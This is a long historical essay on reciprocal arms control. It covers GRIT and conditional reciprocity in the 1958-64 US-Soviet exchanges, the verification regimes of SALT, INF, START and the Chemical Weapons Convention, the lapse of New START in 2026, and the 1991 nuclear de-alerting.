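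In *Arms Control without Treaties?*, Bunn and Holloway (1998) compare GRIT with two other ways of starting an exchange. In tit for tat, a government takes one step without explaining it and waits. In conditional reciprocity, it says what it will do and what it wants in return.

| | GRIT | Tit for tat | Conditional reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces its intention | Yes | No | Yes |
| Takes more steps before the rival replies | Yes | No | No |
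| Specifies the reply it wants | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Pulls back if no reply comes | No | No | Yes |
| Pulls back or retaliates if the rival exploits the step | Probably | Yes | Yes |

A government that starts GRIT therefore takes more risk than it would with the other approaches, in the hope of changing how its rival sees it. Conditional reciprocity is close to ordinary bargaining and is easier for a leader to defend at home.

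### The test moratorium

The United States and the Soviet Union entered the moratorium at different times. Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests in March 1958, just after finishing a series, and reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers did not stop too. The other powers went ahead with tests they had already planned. In August Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped, starting on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September and tested again on 1 and 3 November, after the American pause had begun.

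On 7 November Eisenhower declared that these tests had released the United States from its pledge, but said it would keep holding off for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped as well, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union went nearly 34 months without a test. If Eisenhower had copied his rival's last move, as tit for tat requires, the moratorium would probably have ended in its first week. At the end of 1959 he let even the provisional commitment lapse, and promised only to give notice before resuming tests.

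Both governments said the moratorium was meant to help the Geneva talks, but the talks stalled over on-site inspection. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, with the Berlin crisis at its height, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Bunn and Holloway note that it gave the French tests as a justification. It carried out the first test of the new series on 1 September and more than fifty others in about two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded, at roughly 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

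A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been working on it while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The moratorium did not forbid this, because it stopped explosions but not the design of new bombs, the preparation of test sites or the training of crews. The two sides had therefore matched each other's visible steps while their hidden preparations diverged.

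After the Soviet breakout, the Americans took nearly eight months to prepare their own tests. Better detection of explosions would not have shortened that delay, because the Soviet Union announced its breakout, foreign instruments picked up the blasts at once, and the Americans decided on a response almost immediately. The delay did not prove disastrous, since the United States ran a large test series in 1962 and neither side gained a decisive lead.

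The parties can close such a gap by restraining preparations as well, or each can stay ready to resume. Most preparations, however, take place in laboratories and look like ordinary research. Kennedy chose to stay ready. In March 1962 he said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection, and when he agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, he accepted safeguards from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that included keeping the weapons laboratories strong and being able to resume atmospheric tests quickly. But a rival cannot easily tell such readiness from preparation for a breakout.

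### Tanks in Berlin

Two days before the 50-megaton test, American and Soviet tanks in Berlin took turns backing away from each other. A dispute over whether American officials had to show their papers to East German guards had led to a confrontation at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the new Berlin Wall. On 27 October 1961 tanks from both armies lined up within sight of each other with their guns loaded. About sixteen hours later, the next morning, a Soviet tank pulled back a few metres. An American tank did the same, then another Soviet one, and so on until the street was clear.

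This was nearly the ideal case for matched steps. Each side risked the position of one tank for about a minute, saw the reply immediately, and could have driven forward again if none had come. Halting a nuclear test programme is a larger step, and cheating takes longer to discover.

Washington and Moscow probably arranged the withdrawal in advance. Kennedy's brother Robert had been in touch with a Soviet intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov, and later recalled asking through him for the Soviet tanks to leave first, with an assurance that the American ones would follow. The evidence for what the two men said consists mostly of recollections. If these are accurate, Kennedy and Khrushchev had privately made a small bargain, and Khrushchev agreed to go first because he had some reason to expect the Americans to follow.

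The Cuban missile crisis a year later ended in a similar way. According to Bunn and Holloway, the United States agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey after the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba, provided the Soviet government kept the agreement secret. Osgood wanted steps to be public so that they would change opinion, but this one depended on secrecy because Kennedy did not want to appear to be trading away an ally's missiles.

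### The exchanges of 1963

Kennedy did act publicly the following June, in a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced high-level talks on a test ban. To show good faith, he said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. The Clinton St. Quarterly essay says that Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hot line". In August they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

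The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment", but it has several problems as an experiment. The two leaders had just come close to nuclear war, and both had good reasons to want calmer relations. The test-ban talks were already arranged when Kennedy spoke. Bombers were losing importance to missiles, so Khrushchev may have given up little. Kennedy's promise about testing was conditional reciprocity, as Bunn and Holloway point out, although the language around it resembled GRIT.

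It is unclear whether Kennedy had Osgood's plan in mind. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) says that he was familiar with Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, including a copy that a man in Michigan had sent to the president, but this does not show that Kennedy read it.

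Still, the exchange produced a treaty after years of failure, partly because the two sides limited it to tests that each could detect on its own. A test in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that drifts across borders, where a rival's aircraft can collect it, but an underground test produces a tremor that may look like a small earthquake. Khrushchev had offered two or three inspections of suspicious tremors a year, but the United States wanted more. According to a government history in the LBJ Library (2025), the two sides therefore left underground tests out of the treaty, and after the signing the Soviet Union withdrew its inspection offer, saying that its rivals could monitor a full ban with seismic instruments. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

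The exchange lost momentum that autumn, though the Soviet Union had not cheated. Etzioni reports that Soviet leaders began proposing their own steps, which left Washington to choose between reciprocating and harming the improved mood. West Germany's complaints grew more bitter, officials worried that the public was hoping for too much, and an election was approaching. A government that starts such an exchange cannot control what its rival will offer or what its allies will tolerate.

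### Cutting production on the same day

The Johnson administration nevertheless continued. On 8 January 1964, Johnson announced that the United States would cut its output of enriched uranium by 25 per cent and close four plutonium reactors, and he challenged the Soviet Union to follow (Smith, *LBJ will cut budget, nuclear output*, 1964). Enriched uranium and plutonium are the fissile materials used in nuclear weapons. About two weeks later, he offered to close further plants one by one, with inspection on both sides (Johnson, *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference*, 1964).

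Khrushchev was willing to announce cuts but not to discuss inspection. In a private message in February, Johnson had suggested that the two countries might let each other inspect the plants they closed. The reply of 2 March did not address the suggestion. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had no instructions on the point but recalled the traditional policy of "no inspection without actual disarmament".

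The two governments then arranged the announcements by private message. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev agreed to make a parallel statement on the day Johnson had chosen, and did not object to Johnson mentioning the Soviet plans in his own. Khrushchev would stop building two large plutonium reactors and somewhat reduce production of uranium-235, the explosive part of enriched uranium, but he would not name a figure. He explained that the Soviet Union had to consider the output of all the NATO countries, and that he did not know what France was planning.

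Both leaders announced cuts on 20 April. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcements, Johnson said that his new cuts, together with the earlier ones, would reduce American production of plutonium by 20 per cent and of enriched uranium by 40 per cent over four years. The two countries' steps matched in date and subject, but no one could say whether they matched in size. *LBJ addresses AP luncheon in New York* (1964), an account on the retrospective news site Realtime1960s, notes that there was no provision for inspection and that the effect on total Soviet output was unknown.

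Satellites could eventually have shown whether the Soviet Union was completing the two reactors, if the Americans knew where to look, but not whether it would have finished them without the promise or how hard its existing enrichment plants were running. The Soviet Union also promised to reduce output without stating the starting level or the size of the cut, which made that promise almost impossible to break. American cuts were easier to check because the government named the plants and Congress published the budgets.

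Neither side gave up much. The United States already expected to have more fissile material than it needed, so Johnson could save money while making a gesture. Cutting production also slows the growth of stocks without reducing them. A country that makes 100 units a year and cuts its output by 40 per cent still adds 300 units in five years. Khrushchev told Johnson that the agreement was "not a disarmament measure", but he valued it as proof that the two governments could act by "mutual example". He suggested using the same method to withdraw troops from Germany.

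The Soviet Union and the United States took some matched steps in this period. Bunn and Holloway count about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops withdrawn from the two Germanies, and both governments held down their military budgets. In January 1965, Johnson wrote in *Message From President Johnson to Chairman Kosygin* that they had done this without a formal agreement and had ended the annual increases. But Khrushchev had fallen from power three months earlier, and the American war in Vietnam was about to expand. The matched steps soon stopped, and no treaty obliged either side to continue them.

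### Rivals who pocket concessions

The oldest objection to GRIT is that a hostile rival will accept each concession, give nothing back and wait for the next. Osgood replied that his rules limit what the rival can take, since the early steps are small and the riskier ones depend on the rival's response. If the rival exploits a step, the initiator can resist or reverse the step. The initiator may lose something, but it decides beforehand how much to risk, and it learns about its rival from the result.

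This answer works better against a rival that does nothing than against one that cooperates at first and cheats later. Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that GRIT offers no assurance that a rival that behaves well when little is at stake will still do so when the temptation is greater. Suppose the steps put 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units at risk. A rival can match the first three, giving up 7 in all, and then gain an advantage of 8 by refusing to match the fourth. If every step put 1 unit at risk, it would gain only 1 by refusing, but the two sides would take much longer to achieve anything large.

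Small steps are also easy to dismiss, and even large ones can be. Between 1953 and 1961 Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men, yet the Eisenhower administration called one of the cuts militarily insignificant and said that economic conditions had forced it. The administration was partly right, since Khrushchev wanted the labour for farms and factories, and he undermined his own gesture by boasting about missiles. He abandoned further cuts in 1961, when Kennedy called up reserves over Berlin. To convince a rival, a step has to involve the kind of sacrifice that also makes it dangerous to take.

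The sociologist Horowitz, in his 1965 critique *Unilateral Initiatives*, doubted that misperception was the main problem. He thought advocates of unilateral steps assumed the Soviet Union would follow, and underestimated both the conflict of national interests and the number of Americans whose jobs depended on arms production. Rivals with such interests would be in something close to Deadlock.

Psychologists tested parts of Osgood's plan in experiments. In *Inducing Trust* (1968), Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma framed as an arms race, in which they could convert missiles into factories. Some played against a programmed opponent that was slightly more conciliatory than they had just been, with or without honest advance notice of its moves. These players cooperated more than ordinary pairs usually did. Svenn Lindskold reviewed this and similar experiments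 in 1978 and found support for several of Osgood's rules. Announcing a cooperative intention increased cooperation, repeated conciliatory acts increased trust, and players were exploited less when they were as powerful as their opponents.

These results make GRIT more plausible, but the players risked very little, saw each move immediately and had no allies or generals to satisfy. The historical evidence is mixed. Bunn and Holloway cite statistical studies of relations between states in which GRIT did better than tit for tat, apparently because a single unexplained gesture is too weak to overcome a rival bureaucracy's inertia. But they found that most successful Cold War exchanges used conditional reciprocity, and they believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional exchange in the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis.

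They consider Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 decision to cut 500,000 Soviet troops without conditions the most important exception. It did more to end the Cold War than any other step they studied, including the reciprocal nuclear withdrawals of 1991. NATO responded, but more slowly and on a smaller scale than Soviet commanders thought fair. The commanders complained that Gorbachev had sacrificed the country's security for too little in return, and many people who agreed with them supported the coup against him in August 1991.

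## Destroying missiles under each other's inspection, 1972–2026

### What satellites could count

By the end of the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's missile silos from space, so they could negotiate limits without settling their dispute over inspectors. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement limited long-range missile launchers for five years.

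Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972), as published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and the Soviet Union would check each other through national technical means, a state's own satellites and sensors for watching another state from outside its territory. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. In 1960, the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 aircraft for taking photographs much like those the satellites took.

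The negotiators set limits on things that satellites could count. A silo takes a long time to dig and cannot move, and a missile submarine has to come into port. The negotiators froze the number of fixed land-based launchers and capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. They also agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent, since a larger silo could hold a larger missile.

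Satellites could not count the warheads under a missile's nose cone, find missiles in storage, or show what a closed factory was making. Mobile launchers could move between photographs. The United States wanted to ban mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, but it dropped the demand to get an agreement. Instead, it declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's aims, but this declaration did not bind the Soviet Union.

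The two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission that met in private to handle complaints. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, described its work to senators in a secret hearing, later published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). In 1977 the Soviet Union put a large net over a silo at a test range. It removed the net after the United States objected, though it never conceded that the agreement applied. Soviet officials complained about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos during construction work. The United States insisted that the shelters only kept the weather off, but it cut their size by almost half and stopped using them in 1979.

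The Soviet Union could add missile submarines beyond a certain number only if it dismantled older launchers. Early in 1976 it fell behind on dismantling 41 of 51 launchers and admitted this before the Americans could raise it. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials until then. It kept both promises. The submarines served as collateral, because the Soviet Union could not use them until it had dismantled the overdue launchers. To guard against breakout, the commission's rules also required that restoring a dismantled launcher take substantially longer than building a new one, so a party would gain nothing by saving the remains.

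The commission had more trouble with terms the negotiators had left vague. The two sides had agreed not to convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but had never agreed on what "heavy" meant. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, a much larger missile than its predecessor, the United States complained but could not call it a violation. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, such disputes are inherent in deliberately ambiguous treaty language.

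### Zero on both sides

The SALT limits also failed to cover the Soviet SS-20, whose range of 5,000 kilometres was too short for the limits to apply but long enough to reach most of Western Europe. It carried three warheads, and its crews could move and hide it. According to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, NATO decided in 1979 to seek talks while preparing to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from December 1983.

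In 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles. The Soviet Union, which already had hundreds in place, refused, and it walked out of the talks in November 1983. It accepted the ban in 1987, when the United States also had missiles in Europe to destroy. The American deployment probably made a reciprocal deal possible, but Soviet policy had also changed under Gorbachev. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he agreed in principle to intrusive on-site inspection, which earlier Soviet leaders had resisted.

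Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it came into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019) describes it as the first agreement in which the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals and eliminated an entire category of weapons.

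The INF Treaty provided a way to check all three numbers that McCloy's 1961 argument depended on: how many missiles a state starts with (S), makes afterwards (P) and destroys (D).

To establish S, the two governments exchanged lists of all their missiles, launchers and related structures, with their locations, and updated the lists within thirty days of the treaty's entry into force. Inspectors had sixty days to visit the listed sites, except the missile factories, and compare what they found with the lists. After these baseline inspections, each government updated its figures every six months. Each could also make twenty short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that both used all sixty.

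The lists made some kinds of cheating easy to recognise. The treaty (text in Reagan Library, 1987) required every intermediate-range missile to be at a listed place or in transit, and limited each journey to 25 days. A missile anywhere else was a violation, whatever the reason. But inspectors had no general right to search unlisted places, so each side still relied on its satellites to find missiles the other had not declared.

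### The order of destruction

The two governments destroyed the missiles on this timetable.

| Months after 1 June 1988 | What each side had to achieve |
|---|---|
| 3 | Deployed shorter-range missiles (500–1,000 km), and all their launchers, moved to destruction sites |
| 6 | No missiles of types it had tested but never deployed |
| 18 | No shorter-range missiles |
| 29 | Intermediate-range missiles (1,000–5,500 km) with no more than 200 warheads in all, 180 of them on deployed missiles |
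| 36 | No intermediate-range missiles |

The cuts were unequal because the Soviet Union started with more. Its deployed types of intermediate-range missile could carry about 2,100 warheads, counting three for each of its 654 SS-20s and one for each older missile. All the American missiles covered by the treaty could carry fewer than 850. Both sides had to meet the same ceiling of 200 warheads by month 29, which allowed the Soviet Union at most 66 SS-20s.

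If both sides had reached this ceiling and one had then stopped while the other went on to zero, the cheating side would have had a monopoly of 200 warheads in this class of missile. That would be the most dangerous moment in many disarmament plans, but here each side still had around ten thousand warheads on its longer-range missiles and bombers. They could risk going to zero in one class because they were keeping so many weapons in others.

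The negotiators also controlled which missiles were destroyed first. The American Pershing II, a ballistic missile, could reach its target in minutes, while a cruise missile needed hours. By month 29, ballistic missiles could not make up a larger share of a side's remaining intermediate-range missiles than they had in November 1987. This rule affected only the United States, because all the deployed Soviet types were ballistic. It prevented the Americans from scrapping their cruise missiles first and keeping the Pershings, which the Soviet Union feared more, until the end.

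Shorter-range missiles and their launchers had to go to destruction sites at least 1,000 kilometres apart, so returning them to service would have meant first bringing them back together. As with the battleships of 1922, the owner had to make the weapons hard to use well before it finished destroying them.

Crews burned missile stages or blew them up, cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise and crushed the nose sections. They cut through launchers at places that were not assembly joints, so nobody could bolt the pieces back together. During the first six months each side could also destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them, one at a time and at least six hours apart. It could collect data from these flights only for safety, so that it could not use them as tests. Before destroying a missile, the owner could remove the guidance parts and the nuclear warhead, and the treaty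 let it keep the warhead.

### Watching the factory gates

New production, P, was harder to check. A plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, had assembled SS-20s and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, according to the official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans had to be sure no SS-20 was leaving the plant inside the slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012).

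Up to thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night for as long as thirteen years, but could not go inside. They could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile and, once the equipment was ready, X-ray it. They could also have eight canisters opened each year. The X-rays mattered because, if the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year, opening eight at random would have given only a one-in-ten chance of finding one SS-20 hidden among them.

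The X-ray system, CargoScan, also raised the transparency–security trade-off, because the SS-25 was one of the most modern Soviet missiles. Early in 1990 Soviet officials objected to how the Americans would store magnetic tapes, to the operating procedures and to the safety rules. In March they sent three missile-carrying railcars out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors had one canister opened and checked the other two railcars by hand.

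James Baker, the American Secretary of State, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the protest reflected concern that conservative critics would use the dispute against the next arms treaties. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scan. The system was working by the end of the month. Both governments wanted the larger agreement to survive, which probably did more to resolve the dispute than the wording of the inspection rules.

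In return, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a factory at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. They had the same rights as the American inspectors but less to learn, because the United States was not assembling a permitted missile that resembled a banned one.

The Soviet Union destroyed 600 SS-12s and 192 SS-20s in the first year, almost as many missiles as the United States had to destroy in total. It finished by destroying its last SS-20s on 11 May 1991, according to the State Department, or on 12 May, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States had destroyed its last Pershing II a few days earlier. Together, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

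That total covered only the missiles the two governments had declared. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles that neither government had declared, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too. The Soviet Union said it had handed them over before signing the treaty. A few dozen extra missiles hardly affected the military balance, but nearly two years of inspections had not revealed them.

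### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the two governments had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) explains that they needed an agreed verification system before they could ratify the treaty. Each estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves, whose strength depends on the rock as well as the bomb. The rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carried these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an estimate based on Nevada could make a Soviet test within the limit appear to exceed it.

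The United States wanted to use CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower a cable into the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments measure how quickly it shortens, which gives the explosion's size. The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements, which do not require foreigners to bring equipment so close to a weapon.

In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two governments decided to let the experts compare the methods on real explosions. Each country would set off one bomb at its own test site while both sides took measurements there.

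The first test took place in Nevada in August 1988. Seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room, where Siegfried Hecker, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, worried that the bomb would fizzle (Discover, *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever*). The second followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and not intrusive, which should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

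The experiment helped the two governments agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The experiment also settled a disagreement about instruments and gave seismologists explosions of known size, which they could use to correct their estimates. It could not show directly whether earlier Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test before the treaty came into force, so the Americans never used the new rules to measure a Soviet explosion.

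### Keeping unequal stocks in step

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, extended inspected reductions to intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 of these delivery vehicles and the United States about 2,250. Each side had more than 10,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. Both had to meet the same ceilings in three phases.

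| Years after entry into force | Missiles and bombers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| 5 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| 7 | 1,600 | 6,000 |

These intermediate ceilings limited how far a complying side could fall behind. If one side had gone straight to the final limit of 6,000 warheads while the other stayed at the second ceiling of 7,950, the other would have had about 1.3 times as many. A single seven-year deadline would have allowed one side to reach 6,000 while the other still had over 10,000. The treaty came into force in December 1994, and both sides met the final limits by December 2001.

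The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997, had to work for any number of countries, with stocks of very different sizes. Its negotiators wanted each country to have "undiminished security" while it destroyed its weapons. They based the order of destruction on levelling out, the principle that unequal stocks should converge as they shrink, and set minimum percentages of the most dangerous category of weapons to be destroyed at each stage. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000, so the schedule allowed them to hold roughly the following amounts.

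| Years after April 1997 | Minimum share destroyed | Russia (tonnes left) | United States (tonnes left) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40,000 | 28,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 39,600 | 27,720 | 11,880 |
| 5 | 20% | 32,000 | 22,400 | 9,600 |
| 7 | 45% | 22,000 | 15,400 | 6,600 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The country with more weapons has to destroy more tonnes by each date, so its lead shrinks even though the ratio between the stocks stays the same until the end. The slow start gave countries time to build and test destruction plants. It also left more than half the work for the last three years, when a delay on one side would matter most.

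Russia and the United States both missed the ten-year deadline and then the five-year extension that the Convention allowed. Russia announced that it had finished in 2017, and the United States finished in July 2023. For almost six years, only the United States had a declared stock. This did not start a race to rearm, probably because both countries had nuclear weapons and neither expected to depend on chemical weapons. The schedule also left open whether Russia had kept weapons in secret. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent of a type first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied responsibility.

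### A permanent ban with temporary inspectors

The INF Treaty banned the missiles permanently but allowed inspections for only thirteen years, so inspectors stopped work in 2001. From 2014 to 2018 the State Department reported every year that Russia was violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records. Russia replied that the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles.

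In 2018 Dan Coats, then the American director of national intelligence, said Russia had exploited an exception in the treaty that let a state test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. He said Russia had tested the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test looked lawful, but together they helped Russia develop a banned weapon. Inspectors at the old bases might not have noticed this even if they had still been allowed to visit.

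The United States announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the treaty, and it left that August. Russia then said that the treaty had "ceased to have effect", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Elimination of Their Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles*. The Americans had taken five years to go from a public accusation to withdrawal. They could wait that long because they had cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not restrict.

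New START, which replaced START I in 2011, lost its inspections while its limits were still in force. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), the treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The COVID-19 pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, saying that he could not let Americans into nuclear sites while NATO was openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to keep to the numerical limits.

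Sceptics can argue that inspection accompanies good relations and cannot replace them. Moscow accepted inspectors when Gorbachev already wanted to end the arms race, and shut them out when relations became hostile and reassurance mattered more. Sceptics can add that inspectors missed both the undeclared SS-23s and the later cruise missile, and that Russia faced few consequences for the alleged breach.

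Defenders of the treaties can point out that the inspectors could not visit unlisted sites in 1990 and had no inspection rights by 2014. Where they had access, they confirmed that the Soviet Union had destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. An improvement in relations may also be brief, but the missiles destroyed during it remain destroyed. The defenders are more persuasive about the years of destruction, when neither side fell dangerously behind, and the sceptics about the years afterwards, since neither treaty gave a government much reason to stay once it wanted to leave.

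### Three arsenals without agreed limits

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the American and Russian nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump rejected the offer and said he wanted a completely new agreement, according to IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026). American and Russian negotiators reportedly discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman said any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In 1964, by contrast, Khrushchev had preferred mutual example to a formal agreement.

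Later that month, American officials met Russian and then Chinese officials in Geneva. Russia had decided to keep observing the limits as long as the United States did too, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026), but nobody was inspecting either side.

The American government wants China in any new agreement because the Chinese arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China has refused, and Russia wants British and French weapons to count as well. Adding a third rival makes it harder to define a matched step. If each of the three countries wants as many weapons as the other two combined, no numbers except zero will satisfy them all. If they accept equal ceilings, China can either build up to the American and Russian level or wait for them to come down to its own.

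Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning Trump had told Fox News that China would stop its build-up only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks. China may have softened its position slightly, or Xi may simply have left the demand out.

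In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball noted that the United States was still not negotiating with either country. He proposed that all three, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could check much of the freeze, as they did under SALT. Checking the promise about warheads would require inspectors, because satellite images still cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

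## Taking nuclear forces off alert together, from 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union spent three years destroying the missiles covered by the INF Treaty. In the autumn of 1991, a few months after they finished, they took hundreds of longer-range missiles off alert within weeks and without a treaty.

### What alert means

A nuclear force is on alert when its crews can launch it within minutes of an order. Bombers on alert stand loaded while their crews wait nearby. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a critique published by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, reports that the United States kept about half of its more than 1,500 strategic bombers on alert in 1962. Bombers can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. A land-based missile on alert sits in its silo with its warheads attached, ready to fire by remote command, and nobody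 can recall it after launch.

Alert levels vary more among submarines. In 1997 about half the American missile submarines at sea were on "modified alert", according to *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997). Their crews needed about 18 hours to prepare to fire, which included removing the flood plates from the launch tubes. The submarines could safely wait that long because an enemy would have trouble finding them.

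Missiles in silos cannot be hidden, so both countries prepared to launch them on warning, which means firing after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads arrive. A missile from a nearby submarine could reach Moscow in about 15 minutes, so Russian procedures allowed a few minutes each to detect an attack, decide on a response and pass on the order. US personnel have three or four minutes to judge whether a warning is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

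On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast and alerted their superiors. President Yeltsin conferred with his advisers over the electronic case used to order a nuclear launch. After about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline to respond, officers concluded that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people.

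A stand-down gives leaders more time to discover such a mistake. Unlike disarmament, it leaves the weapons intact, so it does not reduce the damage a war could do.

### The exchange of September and October 1991

The exchange followed the failed coup in Moscow that August. For three days the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff had held the power to launch Soviet nuclear weapons, according to Blair and colleagues. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reported that Soviet commanders had meanwhile put mobile missiles back in their garages to reassure other countries. The Soviet Union also had thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across republics that might soon become independent.

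On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that he would take some American forces off alert and withdraw most short-range weapons. In the address, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), he said that negotiating over the short-range weapons would only keep them in place while talks dragged on. He asked the Soviet Union for specific steps in return but did not wait for them. The next day his defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered the crews of 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles to stand down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991). Gorbachev replied on 5 October.

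| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Off alert, with their weapons in storage | A promise to keep them at low readiness |
| Land-based missiles | 450 off alert | About 500 off alert, and rail-mobile missiles confined to their bases |
| Submarines | Missiles on ten off alert | Six deactivated |
| Short-range weapons on land | All ground-launched types withdrawn for destruction | Artillery shells, land mines and missile warheads withdrawn for dismantling |
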